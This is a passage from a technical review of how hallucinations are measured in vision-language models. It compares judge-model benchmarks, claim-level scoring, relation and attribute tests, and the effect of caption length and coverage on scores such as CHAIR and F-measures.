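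In GAVIE, the judge also grades how much an answer hallucinates. Yan and colleagues found that rankings changed between two runs of this benchmark. The top five models in the first run all scored between 5.44 and 5.72, so small changes in score could reorder them. InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B was second with 5.60 points, then lost only 0.15 in the second run and dropped out of the top five.

Yan and colleagues argue that language models cannot yet grade the degree of hallucination consistently, and that evaluators should ask them simpler questions. They built their own benchmark, HQH, on this idea.

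### HQH: the main answer and extra claims

HQH has 4,000 questions about images, 500 on each of eight topics such as colour, count, spatial relation and text. The images come from Visual Genome, a dataset with detailed annotations. A language model drafted the questions and reference answers from these annotations, and people then removed the unclear or incorrect ones.

The judge works from text alone. From its verdict on the main answer and its count of extra false claims, Yan and colleagues calculate three scores:

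main rate = answers that do not match the reference / all answers

extra claims = total number of extra false claims / all answers

overall rate = answers that do not match the reference or contain an extra false claim / all answers

An answer with both kinds of error counts once in the overall rate. The second score is an average per answer, not a percentage, and can exceed 1. These are the results for three models from 2023 and 2024:

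| | Main rate | Extra claims | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.22 | 37.0% |
| GLM-4V-9B | 32.1% | 0.44 | 42.2% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 40.1% | 0.04 | 40.3% |

GLM-4V-9B answers the questions correctly more often than Qwen-VL-7B, but its overall rate is worse because it adds many more false claims. A single grade would not show this difference.

The number of extra claims depends heavily on how much a model writes. MiniGPT-V2, a 2023 model, accepts a prompt tag that marks the task as question answering. With the tag, its extra false claims fell from 0.68 to 0.04 per answer, but it became only slightly better at answering the questions, with the main rate falling from 68% to 62%.

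HQH gave more stable results than MMHal-Bench. When Yan and colleagues repeated each test, the correlation between the first and second sets of model scores was 0.998 for HQH and 0.88 for MMHal-Bench. They credit the scoring method, but HQH also has about 42 times as many questions, which makes averages more stable with any method. They could have applied both scoring methods to the same answers to separate the two causes.

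HQH's scores also correlated better with human judgements (0.96, against 0.75 for MMHal-Bench and 0.79 for GAVIE). This may be partly because the people were asked to judge whether an answer contained anything inconsistent with the image. HQH measures nearly the same thing, whereas MMHal-Bench ratings also reward informativeness.

HQH's main rate also has a weakness, because an answer can fail to match the reference without stating anything false. "I cannot tell" does not match any reference that gives a fact, although under the MMHal-Bench prompt, the judge should accept such an answer. HQH's main rate is therefore closer to an error rate than to a strict hallucination rate.

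*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a hallucination rate that counts an answer as hallucinated only if it resembles a wrong answer that annotators listed in advance. An answer that matches neither a correct answer nor a listed wrong one passes. The benchmark lists an average of 0.84 wrong answers per question, so the rate may miss mistakes that the annotators didn't expect.

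### Checking each claim

A judge can also split an answer into separate claims and check them one by one. FaithScore, a metric from 2023, is an early example. The fuzzing paper includes two scores of this kind, which compare each claim with known answers, the instructions in the prompt, outside knowledge and facts about the image. The first uses fixed rules and smaller language tools:

breakdown rate = claims that are unsupported or contradicted / all claims

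The structured rate uses a GPT model to split the answer into claims and check them. It gives each claim a severity from 0 to 1 and averages the severities, so a small mistake can count for less than an invented object.

The kitchen scene shows how the methods differ. Suppose the question is "How many cups are on the table?" and the reference answer is "Two". A model replies:

> There are two cups on the table, next to a bowl and a knife. A woman stands to the right of the table.

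The reply makes five claims: there are two cups, a bowl, a knife and a woman, and the woman is on the right. There is no knife and the woman is on the left, so two of the five claims are false. The table compares this reply with three others. It assumes the judge has complete information about the image, and the MMHal-Bench ratings are plausible examples.

| Reply | MMHal-Bench rating | HQH main answer | HQH extra false claims | Share of false claims |
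|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Two." | 4 | correct | 0 | 0% |
| The reply above | 2 | correct | 2 | 40% |
| The same reply with five more true claims | 2 | correct | 2 | 20% |
| "Three." | 1 | wrong | 0 | 100% |

If an answer contains two false claims, doubling its total number of claims by adding true ones halves the share that are false, but the reader still receives both false claims. A model could therefore improve its claim-based score by adding obvious facts. Counting false claims avoids this problem but tends to penalise models that write more. Reporting both the number and the share avoids having to choose between them.

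The share of false claims also depends on how the judge splits the text, so two judges could agree on every fact in the image and still report different rates. If the judge treats "a woman stands to the right of the table" as one claim, the reply has four claims and 50% of them are false.

A real judge may have much less information about the image. With only the reference answer and the object list "woman, table, bowl, cup, cat", it can infer that the knife is an error, but it cannot determine where the woman is standing. If her position were the only mistake, a judge using the MMHal-Bench prompt might miss it and give the reply a 5. The breakdown rate would count the position as unsupported, but it would also count the correct position, on the left, as unsupported, so it can report false hallucinations.

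In the fuzzing paper's comparison with human raters, an overall grade from 0 to 10 agreed with the raters better than either claim-based score did. This conflicts with Yan and colleagues' view that language models should not grade hallucination directly. The two studies used different questions, judges and measures of agreement, so neither shows which method is better in general. Claim-by-claim checking still has the advantage that a person can see which statement the judge rejected and correct the verdict.

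### Length and style

A judge model may score long answers higher even when they are no more accurate. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023 when they trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model's score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades general answer quality, rose from 86.3 to 93.4, while its average on MMHal-Bench stayed at 1.8. They attribute this to the model learning to write longer answers rather than to hallucinate less. Some of the longer answers may have been more helpful, so the higher score was not necessarily a mistake.

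The MMHal-Bench prompt favours detail, because the judge is instructed to encourage analysis and to give the top rating only to answers that contain it. But an uninformative answer without a hallucination gets a 3, more than a very informative answer with one hallucination. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside their test.

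Longer answers can also raise a model's measured hallucination rate. The fuzzing paper's metric based on listed wrong answers counted hallucinations in 32% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and 28% of GPT-5.2's. The paper attributes part of the gap between the two model families to Gemini's longer answers, which are more likely to include something that resembles a listed wrong answer. The claim-based scores suggest that Gemini models are not substantially more prone to fabrication than GPT models.

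These results do not show how much length alone affects a judge, because the content of the answers differed too. An evaluator could measure this by adding harmless sentences to saved answers and grading them again. The evidence here also doesn't establish how much confident wording affects a judge. An evaluator could test that by rewriting the answers in a more or less assertive tone, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the grades.

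### Leniency towards related models

GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested on HQH, where it came first with an overall hallucination rate of 37.0%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B came second with 38.9%. Even a slight bias in GPT-4o's grading towards its own answers could explain the difference. GPT models also did best in the fuzzing paper, which used GPT-based judges.

A model can lead under a related judge without being favoured. Yu and colleagues had people judge hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, and GPT-4V still beat the next-best models by about 20 points. HQH also leaves less room for preference than an open-ended grade, since the judge compares the main answer with a fixed reference. But neither argument rules out favouritism as the cause of a lead of only two points. Evaluators can test such a lead by having a model from another company judge the same answers.

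### Image or written description

A judge that sees the image can check details that nobody wrote down, but its own visual errors can then affect the grade. GPT-4o, the judge that Amirloo and colleagues chose, failed to match the reference answer on a third of HQH's questions. A judge may also share errors with the model it is grading. If both mistake a cat for a dog, the judge will accept the false answer.

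Yan and colleagues prefer to give HQH's judge text rather than the image, citing an earlier study in which language models with detailed image descriptions could outperform judges that saw the images. Text works well for HQH's main answers because each question asks about one fact and people have checked the reference. It is less suitable for the extra claims, which may concern parts of the image that the description doesn't mention.

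Whether to show the judge the image therefore depends on how much of the possible answer the text covers. For "How many cups are on the table?", a verified reference is enough, and showing the image mainly adds a chance of error. For "Describe the image in detail", a few category names and a short human answer cover too little, so the judge should also see the image, as in Amirloo and colleagues' version. An evaluator with enough resources can grade the answers both with and without the image and have a person check those where the verdicts differ. A person should also check some of the answers where the verdicts agree, because both can be wrong in the same way.

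## Errors about relations, attributes and counts

The kitchen description puts the woman to the right of the table instead of to its left. This error affects neither CHAIR nor POPE, which only check whether objects are present.

The table lists six kinds of error, with invented examples from the kitchen, and what each procedure needs in order to detect them.

| Error | Example | Object-list matching | Yes/no probing | Judge model |
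|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent object | a knife that isn't there | if the list covers knives | if a question asks about a knife | if the reference or the image rules out a knife |
| Wrong attribute | a blue bowl called red | no | if a question asks about its colour | if the reference gives the colour or the judge sees it correctly |
| Wrong count | "three cups" | no | if a question gives a number | if the reference gives the number or the judge counts correctly |
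| Wrong relation | "to the right of the table" | no | if a question asks about that pair of objects | if the reference gives positions or the judge sees them correctly |
| Wrong action | the standing woman "sits" | no | if a question asks what she is doing | if the reference mentions it or the judge sees it correctly |
| Misread text | "SALT" on a jar read as "MALT" | no | if a question quotes the text | if the reference contains the text or the judge can read it |

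Researchers classify similar errors differently. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a set of human-labelled caption errors, treats calling a dog a cat as an object error, whereas *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) treats calling a taxi a bus as a misdescription, because an object is present but wrongly described. Percentages for each kind of error are therefore comparable only within one annotation scheme.

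### How common these errors are

Human corrections of free-form answers indicate roughly how much object-based scores miss. Yu and colleagues had people correct the hallucinated passages in answers that Muffin, a 2023 model, gave to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17%, attributes for 10% and actions for 5%.

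In a separate test of 146 answers per model, people found a hallucination of some kind in 46% of GPT-4V's answers, but a hallucination about an object in only 23%. Half of the answers with a hallucination therefore contained no object error, so even a flawless object-based metric would not have detected the errors in them. The result for LLaVA-1.5 was similar (61% and 31%).

HQH, the set of free-form questions by Yan and colleagues, groups its topics into three levels. The object level covers existence and count, the attribute level covers colour and action, and the scene level covers spatial relations, comparisons, surroundings and text. These are the shares of main answers that did not match the reference:

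| | Object level | Attribute level | Scene level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 54% | 39% | 58% |
| Qwen-VL-7B (2023) | 53% | 31% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 41% | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 31% | 23% | 39% |

The scene level had the highest error rate in 28 of the 30 rows of results, which cover models from 2023 and 2024. Relations are only part of that level, so these results do not show how much worse models are at relations alone. Existence questions were also difficult, with an average error rate of 54%.

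### AMBER's yes/no questions

Besides its caption scores, AMBER has a yes/no part with 4,924 questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. For each attribute, the annotators recorded a correct value and a wrong one, such as "lie" and "run" for a dog that is lying down. Templates turn these into questions about states (such as colour and shape), numbers and actions. For example, "Are there three cups in this image?" would test a count.

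Wang and colleagues treat "no" as the positive answer, so recall is the share of false statements that a model rejects. Every existence question is about an absent object, which means that a model answering "no" to everything gets a perfect score on that part. The other two parts contain both kinds of question:

| | Attributes: accuracy | Relations: accuracy | Relations: false statements rejected |
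|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 56% | 60% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72% | 74% | 60% |
| Qwen-VL | 82% | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-4V | 80% | 84% | 90% |

All four models are from 2023. GPT-4V's accuracy was 88% on numbers, 83% on actions and 77% on states. mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to nearly every relation question and still reached 60%, because "yes" is the correct answer to about 59% of them.

The relation part is also narrower than its name suggests, because its only question is "Is there direct contact between the {object 1} and {object 2} in this image?" It can't test, for example, which side of the table the woman is on. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes it as covering spatial or semantic relationships, which could lead readers to think the score measures more than it does.

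The more recent *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how far an intervention lowered each error rate, both in percentage points and as a percentage of the original rate, so the original rates can be calculated. Before the intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly answered "yes" to about 8% of the questions about absent objects on POPE's adversarial split, 22% of AMBER's existence questions and 46% of its relation questions. For InternVL3-8B, the rates were about 16%, 23% and 41%, and about 51% on attribute questions. A good POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model makes few of the other errors. However, the correct answer to every question in this test was "no", so the rates also reflect how readily each model answers "yes".

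### Attributes in H-POPE

In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) extended POPE to colour, material and shape. They used COCO images with attribute labels from another dataset, and asked two questions about objects and four about attributes per image. They chose the false attributes in four ways. Three follow POPE's random, popular and adversarial splits, and the fourth takes an attribute from another object in the same image. For example, if a green tree stands near a road sign, the question is whether the sign is green.

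When the false attributes were chosen at random, LLaVA answered 81% of the object questions and 67% of the attribute questions correctly, and InstructBLIP answered 86% and 72%. Pham and Schott describe borrowed attributes as the hardest setting for all three models they tested, but in their results this holds only for InstructBLIP. LLaVA did slightly worse with attributes chosen because they often appear together. All three models are from 2023, so H-POPE provides better evidence that attributes need separate questions than it does about how well current models answer them.

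The answer key can also be inconsistent. In an example from Pham and Schott, it lists the same fence as wooden, iron and metal. A LLaVA-style answer such as "No, the fence is made of metal" then counts as an error on both the wood and the iron question, although it may be right about the wood and the disagreement about iron is partly a matter of wording.

### Three relation benchmarks

R-Bench, Reefknot and MMRel each ask thousands of questions about relations, but their makers produced the false statements differently.

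*Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces R-Bench, a set of yes/no questions about relations between objects. A language model wrote 24,897 questions from human captions of each image and a set of relations extracted from COCO captions, and 11,651 remained after two weeks of manual filtering. In some questions, coloured boxes mark the two objects, so the model being tested has to judge that particular pair. LLaVA-1.5 scored 71% on the ordinary questions but only 53% on those with boxes, where it answered "yes" 92% of the time. It correctly named the object in a box 71% of the time, so failing to identify the objects is unlikely to explain the whole drop. It scored 78% on POPE-style questions about the objects in the same relation questions.

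*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains yes/no, multiple-choice and open questions about relations that people had annotated in Visual Genome. The relations are either spatial terms, such as "behind", or actions, such as "eating". GPT-4o got 41% of the multiple-choice questions about spatial terms wrong, compared with 12% of those about actions. On open questions, however, its error rate was lower for spatial terms (43%) than for actions (49%).

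*MMRel* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers spatial relations, actions and comparisons of size. The researchers had GPT-4V label real photographs, corrected the labels by hand and added generated images. They made false spatial statements by swapping the two objects, so "the dog is left of the cat" became "the cat is left of the dog". On real photographs, GPT-4o scored only 59% on spatial relations. It accepted 98% of the true statements, but also about 80% of the false ones.

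Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Relations Break*, tested three models from 2025 on parts of these benchmarks:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Bench, yes/no | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Reefknot, yes/no | 77% | 75% | 72% |
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 89% | 86% | 80% |
| MMRel, yes/no | 90% | 91% | 64% |

Newer models may do better, though spatial terms remained difficult for GPT-5.1. It correctly answered 74% of Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about spatial terms, compared with 95% of those about actions.

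The R-Bench scores are less impressive than they look. DeepSeek-Janus-7B, another model in the same study, scored exactly 64.66% whether the images were upright or turned to either side, as a model that always gives the same answer would. "Yes" is the correct answer to 65% of R-Bench's ordinary questions, so always answering "yes" may be enough for that score. Llama-3.2-11B, a small open model from 2024, scored 81%, slightly more than GPT-5.1. Unclear questions or wrong labels may be lowering the best scores, as they did on POPE.

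### Answers without the image

A model can answer some relation questions from the wording alone, because some relations are more likely than others. Nie and colleagues criticise two earlier benchmarks for false statements such as "man riding shirt", which a language model can reject without the picture. For actions, they had GPT-3.5 write plausible alternatives, such as "man bakes cake" for a picture of a man eating cake, and checked them by hand. Zheng and colleagues had reviewers remove questions like "Is the window on the wall?".

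Swapping the objects works for left and right, since neither order is more likely in general, but it works less well for size, because a model can reject "the watermelon is smaller than the apple" without looking at the image. GPT-4o scored 95% on MMRel's size comparisons in real photographs but 71% on those in generated images. A model that relied on typical sizes would show such a gap, although generated images may also be harder to interpret.

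Reefknot's multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness because their three wrong options are chosen at random. GPT-5.1 scored higher on action questions with four options (95%) than with two (81%), even though guessing is less likely to succeed with four. The random options are probably too implausible for the objects in the question.

The way models learn also gives reason to expect such guessing. Chen and Li tracked LLaVA-1.5-7B as it was trained to follow instructions about images. The probability it gave to the training answers rose almost as much when they hid the image as when they showed it.

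Running a benchmark again without the images is a direct way to check how many questions a model can answer without seeing them. The papers that introduced AMBER, H-POPE, R-Bench, Reefknot and MMRel do not include this check in their main results. R-Bench comes closest because it includes a few pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a motorcycle with one wheel. The best of four models answered half of the questions about these pictures correctly, but there were too few pictures for a precise estimate.

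*HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on 960 general visual questions with and without the images. Models that can't run without an image received a plain grey one. Accuracy was between 49% and 60% without the images and between 57% and 94% with them. The paper also repeated its main analysis using only the questions each model got wrong without the image. A relation benchmark could report accuracy on the same kind of subset, which would remove many of the questions that a model can guess.

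Another remedy is to change how the questions are written. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) compares four versions of questions about the same 540 images. One version is written directly from the image, without using an existing question and answer, to reduce hints in the wording.

### Why relations are harder to score than objects

An image has many more relations than objects. The kitchen has six things worth listing (the woman, the table, the bowl, two cups and the cat), which form 15 pairs. The bowl, for example, is on the table, above the cat and near the cups. Each pair also has several true relations.

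No annotator writes down every relation in an image. Wu, Ji and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 object words but only 1.3 relation words per COCO caption, and 97,522 of the 591,753 captions had no relation word. CHAIR makes some errors by treating objects missing from its reference set as absent from the image, but the same rule for relations would label most true statements as hallucinations.

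Reefknot's open questions have this problem on a smaller scale. A language model checks whether the answer and the annotated relation imply each other. If the annotation is "cup on table" and a model answers that the cup is beside the bowl, the answer is true but fails the check. Zheng and colleagues found that many of Qwen-VL's open answers were unrelated to the labels, and its measured hallucination rate was over 70%. Some of those answers may have been true.

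Left and right also depend on the point of view. If the woman faces the camera, an object on the viewer's left is on her right. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in its answer key by calculating left and right from the objects' positions in the picture, which gives the viewer's perspective. A model that answers from the woman's perspective is still wrong under that key, so the question should specify the perspective.

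Rotating images can also cause defensible answers to be scored as hallucinations. When Shin and colleagues turned the images 90° clockwise and kept the original answers, accuracy on MMRel fell to 59% for GPT-5.1, 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They count these errors as relation hallucination because people mentally correct for the rotation. But an object that was to the left of a table is now above it, so a model that describes the picture as displayed is marked wrong.

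Vague terms cause further disagreement, since two people can look at the same cup and bowl and differ on whether they are "near" each other. Nie and colleagues therefore limited MMRel's spatial terms to left, right, on or over, and under. This makes the answers easier to verify, but the benchmark does not test the vaguer terms that models often use in their own descriptions.

### Judging relations claim by claim

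Claim-by-claim checking can test the relations a model states, whereas yes/no questions test only relations chosen in advance. In *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) extract every claim of the form (object, relation, object) from an answer. The kitchen description would yield (woman, to the right of, table), and the judge can mark the relation as false while accepting both objects. With this method, they found that relation errors were a more serious problem than object errors in the models they tested.

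The format covers only relations between two objects, so counts such as "two cups" and attributes such as "a red bowl" need separate checks. An invented object can also produce several false claims. If a model describes a nonexistent knife as lying on the table, beside the bowl and near the cups, that mistake counts as three errors unless the evaluator counts absent objects separately.

The larger difficulty is that the judge may not be able to tell from the reference or the image where things are. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o grade three models' open answers about real photographs on a scale from 0 to 10. The models scored between 1.22 and 1.31 on spatial relations and between 5.26 and 5.28 on actions. These differences are too small to rank the models, and Nie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's own weakness with relations is partly responsible.

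*GLSim* (2025) tested ways to detect hallucinations in captions, using GPT-4o's labels on captions of 500 COCO images as the correct answers because no comprehensive benchmark marks attribute and relation errors word by word. A detector that disagrees with GPT-4o therefore loses points even when GPT-4o is wrong. Evaluators who use such labels should have people check a sample of the relation claims separately, because a model that labels objects reliably may not label positions reliably.

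## Short answers and omissions

A model can also avoid errors by saying less. Suppose that each object a caption names has a 5% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others. The chance that a caption naming n objects contains at least one hallucination is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

CHAIR-s is the share of captions that name at least one object not in the image, so it tends to be higher for longer captions. If a model has a 5% chance of being wrong about each object it names, and its errors are independent, the expected CHAIR-s is 14% for captions that name 3 objects and 54% for captions that name 15. CHAIR-i, the share of named objects that are not in the image, averages 5% for both. It rises with length only if the model is wrong more often about the objects it names later.

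*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, on describing 400 COCO images under different length limits. Raising the limit from 64 to 128 tokens lengthened the average caption from 50 words to 84 and raised CHAIR-i from 10.7% to 17.9%. If the number of objects mentioned grew in proportion to the number of words, about 28% of the objects in the added text were hallucinations.

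Errors also depend on one another. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed hallucinated objects from the second sentence of captions, and the sentences that followed contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones. If errors cluster in the same captions, CHAIR-s is lower than the formula predicts, because a caption with four hallucinations counts only once.

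### Weighing errors against omissions

Suppose an image has 10 annotated objects and two captions. Caption A names 12 objects, 9 of which are in the image. Caption B names only 2, and both are in the image.

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-i | 25% | 0% |
| Coverage | 90% | 20% |
| F1 | 82% | 33% |
| F with β = 0.2 | 75% | 87% |

B is better on CHAIR-i, which ignores the eight objects it leaves out. The last two rows combine precision (here 100% minus CHAIR-i) with coverage, using the general formula

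F = (1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage)

With β = 1, this is F1, which weights precision and coverage equally. With β = 0.2, precision has 25 times the weight of coverage. For these captions, the ranking changes at about β = 0.29.

The weight determines how confident a model should be before it mentions an object. Suppose the model that wrote caption B detects a possible third object. Naming it raises the expected F1 if the chance of being right is above 17%. With β = 0.2, that chance has to be above 83%. Under CHAIR-i alone, naming the object can never help, because the score is already perfect. The right threshold depends on how much worse a false object is than a missing one for the person who uses the description, so choosing the weight is a value judgement that no calculation can settle. Reporting only one of these scores makes that judgement for the reader.

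OPOPE ("offline POPE") uses β = 0.2. It takes its answers from a caption instead of asking the model questions, and counts an object as a "yes" if the caption mentions it. Giving coverage little weight is reasonable here because a caption can omit an object without denying that it is there. But the score then barely changes when a model starts to leave out more.

*Tell Models Where to Deviate* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested DARES, a method that adjusts a model's internal states while it writes. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model, DARES raised OPOPE's F-score from 93.2% to 93.6%. Precision rose by about one point, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.4%. The published scores imply that the share of present objects that the model mentioned fell from roughly 67% to 59%. AMBER's Cover score also fell, from 64.8% to 56.4%.

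### Rewording the prompt

An evaluator can change the length of captions without meaning to. Yan and colleagues ran AMBER's caption test with two prompts that ask for the same thing, "Describe the image." and "Provide a description of the image." These are the results for four models from 2023:

| Model | Words, original | CHAIR, original | Words, reworded | CHAIR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
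| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 105 | 15.1% | 10 | 3.7% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 81 | 8.5% | 11 | 3.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 56 | 10.9% | 23 | 4.4% |
| Otter | 47 | 10.2% | 63 | 12.8% |

The first model in the table had the worst score of the four with the original prompt and the second best with the reworded one, which shortened its captions to a tenth of their length. Otter wrote more with the reworded prompt, and its score got worse. For all four models, scores improved when captions got shorter and worsened when they got longer.

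Removing the fixed object list does not stop short captions from scoring better. When a reworded prompt shortened InstructBLIP's captions from 103 words to 10, its hallucination rate on OpenCHAIR fell from 52.5% to 26.1%. The model ranked second with the reworded prompt but outside the top five with the original. Across all 20 model versions, scores with the two prompts correlated at 0.53 for AMBER's captions and 0.55 for OpenCHAIR.

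Tests that ask specific questions were much more stable, with corresponding correlations of 0.88 for MMHal-Bench, 0.91 for GAVIE and 0.99 for HQH. A question such as "What colour is the bowl?" largely determines how much the model needs to say, whereas a request for a description leaves that open.

Yes/no probing is the least sensitive to response length because the score depends on one word. Some models add an explanation after their answer, and Yan and colleagues found that correct answers often came with explanations that contradicted them. Accuracy on POPE does not count these errors, so adding an explanation does not lower a model's score.

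### Methods that reduce coverage

Many methods that lower CHAIR also shorten captions or remove objects from them. For example, Sandhu and colleagues retrained 32 attention heads, small components that control which parts of the input a model draws on. They chose heads whose attention to the image was weaker around hallucinated words, and penalized object words whenever these heads attended weakly to the image. CHAIR-s fell from 37% to 23%, but captions also shrank from 61 words to 30, and coverage fell from 78% to 70%.

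The captions are shorter partly because the retraining taught the model to prefer COCO's human captions, which are short, to its own hallucinated ones. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as a mixture of fewer hallucinations and a general shift towards saying less.

*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) deliberately changes when a model stops writing. During training, a model learns to raise the probability of the next word in an example caption and to lower that of everything else, including the marker that ends the text. If the example goes on to details the model cannot make out, the model learns to keep writing beyond what it sees. Yue and colleagues left the end marker out of the calculation wherever the example continues, so that training no longer discourages stopping there. They trained three existing models in this way on detailed captions:

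| Model | Words | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 101 → 80 | 50.0% → 40.2% | 15.4% → 12.3% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 58 → 40 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87 → 62 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

CHAIR-s fell by similar amounts for LLaVA-7B and MiniGPT-v2, but the score alone would not show that their outputs changed in different ways. LLaVA-7B was almost as likely as before to be wrong about each object it named, so its gain came mostly from naming fewer objects. MiniGPT-v2 wrote 29% fewer words and still mentioned as much of what was in the images.

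Yue and colleagues also computed FaithScore, which measures the share of claims in a caption that the image supports. On the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, CHAIR-s fell from 47.2% to 36.8%, but FaithScore rose only from 87.6% to 88.8%, and its sentence-level version fell from 73.1% to 72.8%. FaithScore does not improve just because a caption makes fewer claims, and it does not count omissions.

### Stronger settings

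Many methods have a setting that controls how strongly they intervene. Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, rejects a chosen share of the objects a model mentions. The table gives its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO. The last column is calculated from their CHAIR-i and coverage figures.

| Mentions rejected | Tokens per caption | CHAIR-s | Coverage | F1 | F with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 50.0% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 85.8% |
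| 20% | 113 | 29.2% | 77.8% | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| 30% | 109 | 16.2% | 71.7% | 82.0% | 94.5% |
| 40% | 102 | 6.6% | 63.0% | 76.8% | 96.1% |
| 50% | 96 | 3.6% | 53.7% | 69.6% | 96.0% |

The best setting is 20% by F1, 40% by the precision-weighted F and 50% by CHAIR-s. At 20%, the method removes many errors and few real objects, which improves all of these measures except coverage. Above 20%, it loses more coverage for each further reduction in errors.

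The attention-based method PAI shows the same pattern in figures that Wang and Lai quote from its original paper. At a moderate strength, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 46.2% to 42.4%, with an F1 of 76.9%. At a higher strength, CHAIR-s fell to 7.8%, but F1 fell to 62.6%.

The loss of coverage also depends on the model, so a result from one model is a poor guide to the same method's effect on another. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, 2026) applied PAI to two models from 2023. On Shikra, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 48.5% to 21.4%, while Cover fell from 51.4% to 33.5%. On LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 31.1% to 23.2%, while Cover rose from 49.4% to 50.5%.

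Averaging several error scores does not account for omissions if none of the scores measures coverage. Hu and colleagues summarise AMBER by the mean of its three hallucination scores. For LLaVA-1.5, this mean is 9.3% with the complete version of DARES and 2.3% with an intermediate version. However, the intermediate version mentions only 28.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.3% for the complete one. Hu and colleagues took coverage into account and chose the complete version despite its higher mean hallucination score.

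### Whether length causes the errors

Shorter captions do not always contain fewer errors. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between caption length and hallucination, but they studied only single-sentence captions, in which a link would be hard to detect.

*BTS* (Shin, 2026) provides a better counterexample. It tests a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts the scores a model produces when it gets no image. The method shortened LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions by 16%, from 83.6 words to 69.8, but raised CHAIR-i from 25.7% to 28.2%. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.3 to 4.7 points. CHAIR-s also rose, from 51.4% to 54.8%, though that difference could be due to chance. Coverage stayed at 79%. The method seems to have made the model less accurate about the objects it named, by enough to outweigh any benefit from shorter captions. Shin used a new implementation of CHAIR's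 synonym matching, so these percentages are comparable only with each other.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, attribute errors in long answers to context rather than length itself. They recorded the relative position of hallucinated objects in captions from three 2023 models and found that most came late. They then either cropped each image to its central third or put two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asked for other details. Hallucinations appeared earlier after both changes, and earlier still as the prompt described more of the image.

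Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model tries to give a complete, coherent answer without repeating itself, so once it has described everything it can recognise, it adds objects that are likely to be in the scene. It reaches that point sooner when the image is cropped or the prompt has already covered the obvious things. The hallucinated objects were also fairly consistent across prompts. When they gave a model five different prompts for the same image, on average only about 30% of its hallucinated objects appeared in just one answer.

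The position measure shows where the errors are but not how many there are, so a caption with one early hallucination would score worse than one with three late ones. Still, Yue and colleagues' study of when LLaVA-1.5-7B stops writing produced results compatible with the explanation. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to end its description, while joining a second image to the first made it less likely. Hiding the beginning of the text it had already written also made it less likely to stop. The model therefore seems to compare its text with the image, even though training on very detailed captions pushes it to continue.

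If this is right, a fixed word limit is a crude remedy. A 50-word limit would cut real objects from the description of a crowded kitchen but leave room for invented ones in the description of an empty beach. Whichever explanation is correct, scores are still hard to compare, because a prompt or training method that changes how much a model writes can change its score.

### Equal token limits

The simplest control is to give every model the same maximum number of tokens. Sandhu and colleagues did this at three limits:

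| Limit | Words, unmodified | CHAIR-s, unmodified | Words, with method | CHAIR-s, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 50 | 28.0% | 28 | 21.5% |
| 80 tokens | 61 | 36.5% | 30 | 23.0% |
| 128 tokens | 84 | 51.3% | 44 | 21.5% |

The method has the lower error rate at every limit, so the limit alone cannot have produced the gain. But the limit does not make the captions equally long. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that at 64 tokens, the unmodified model still writes almost twice as much.

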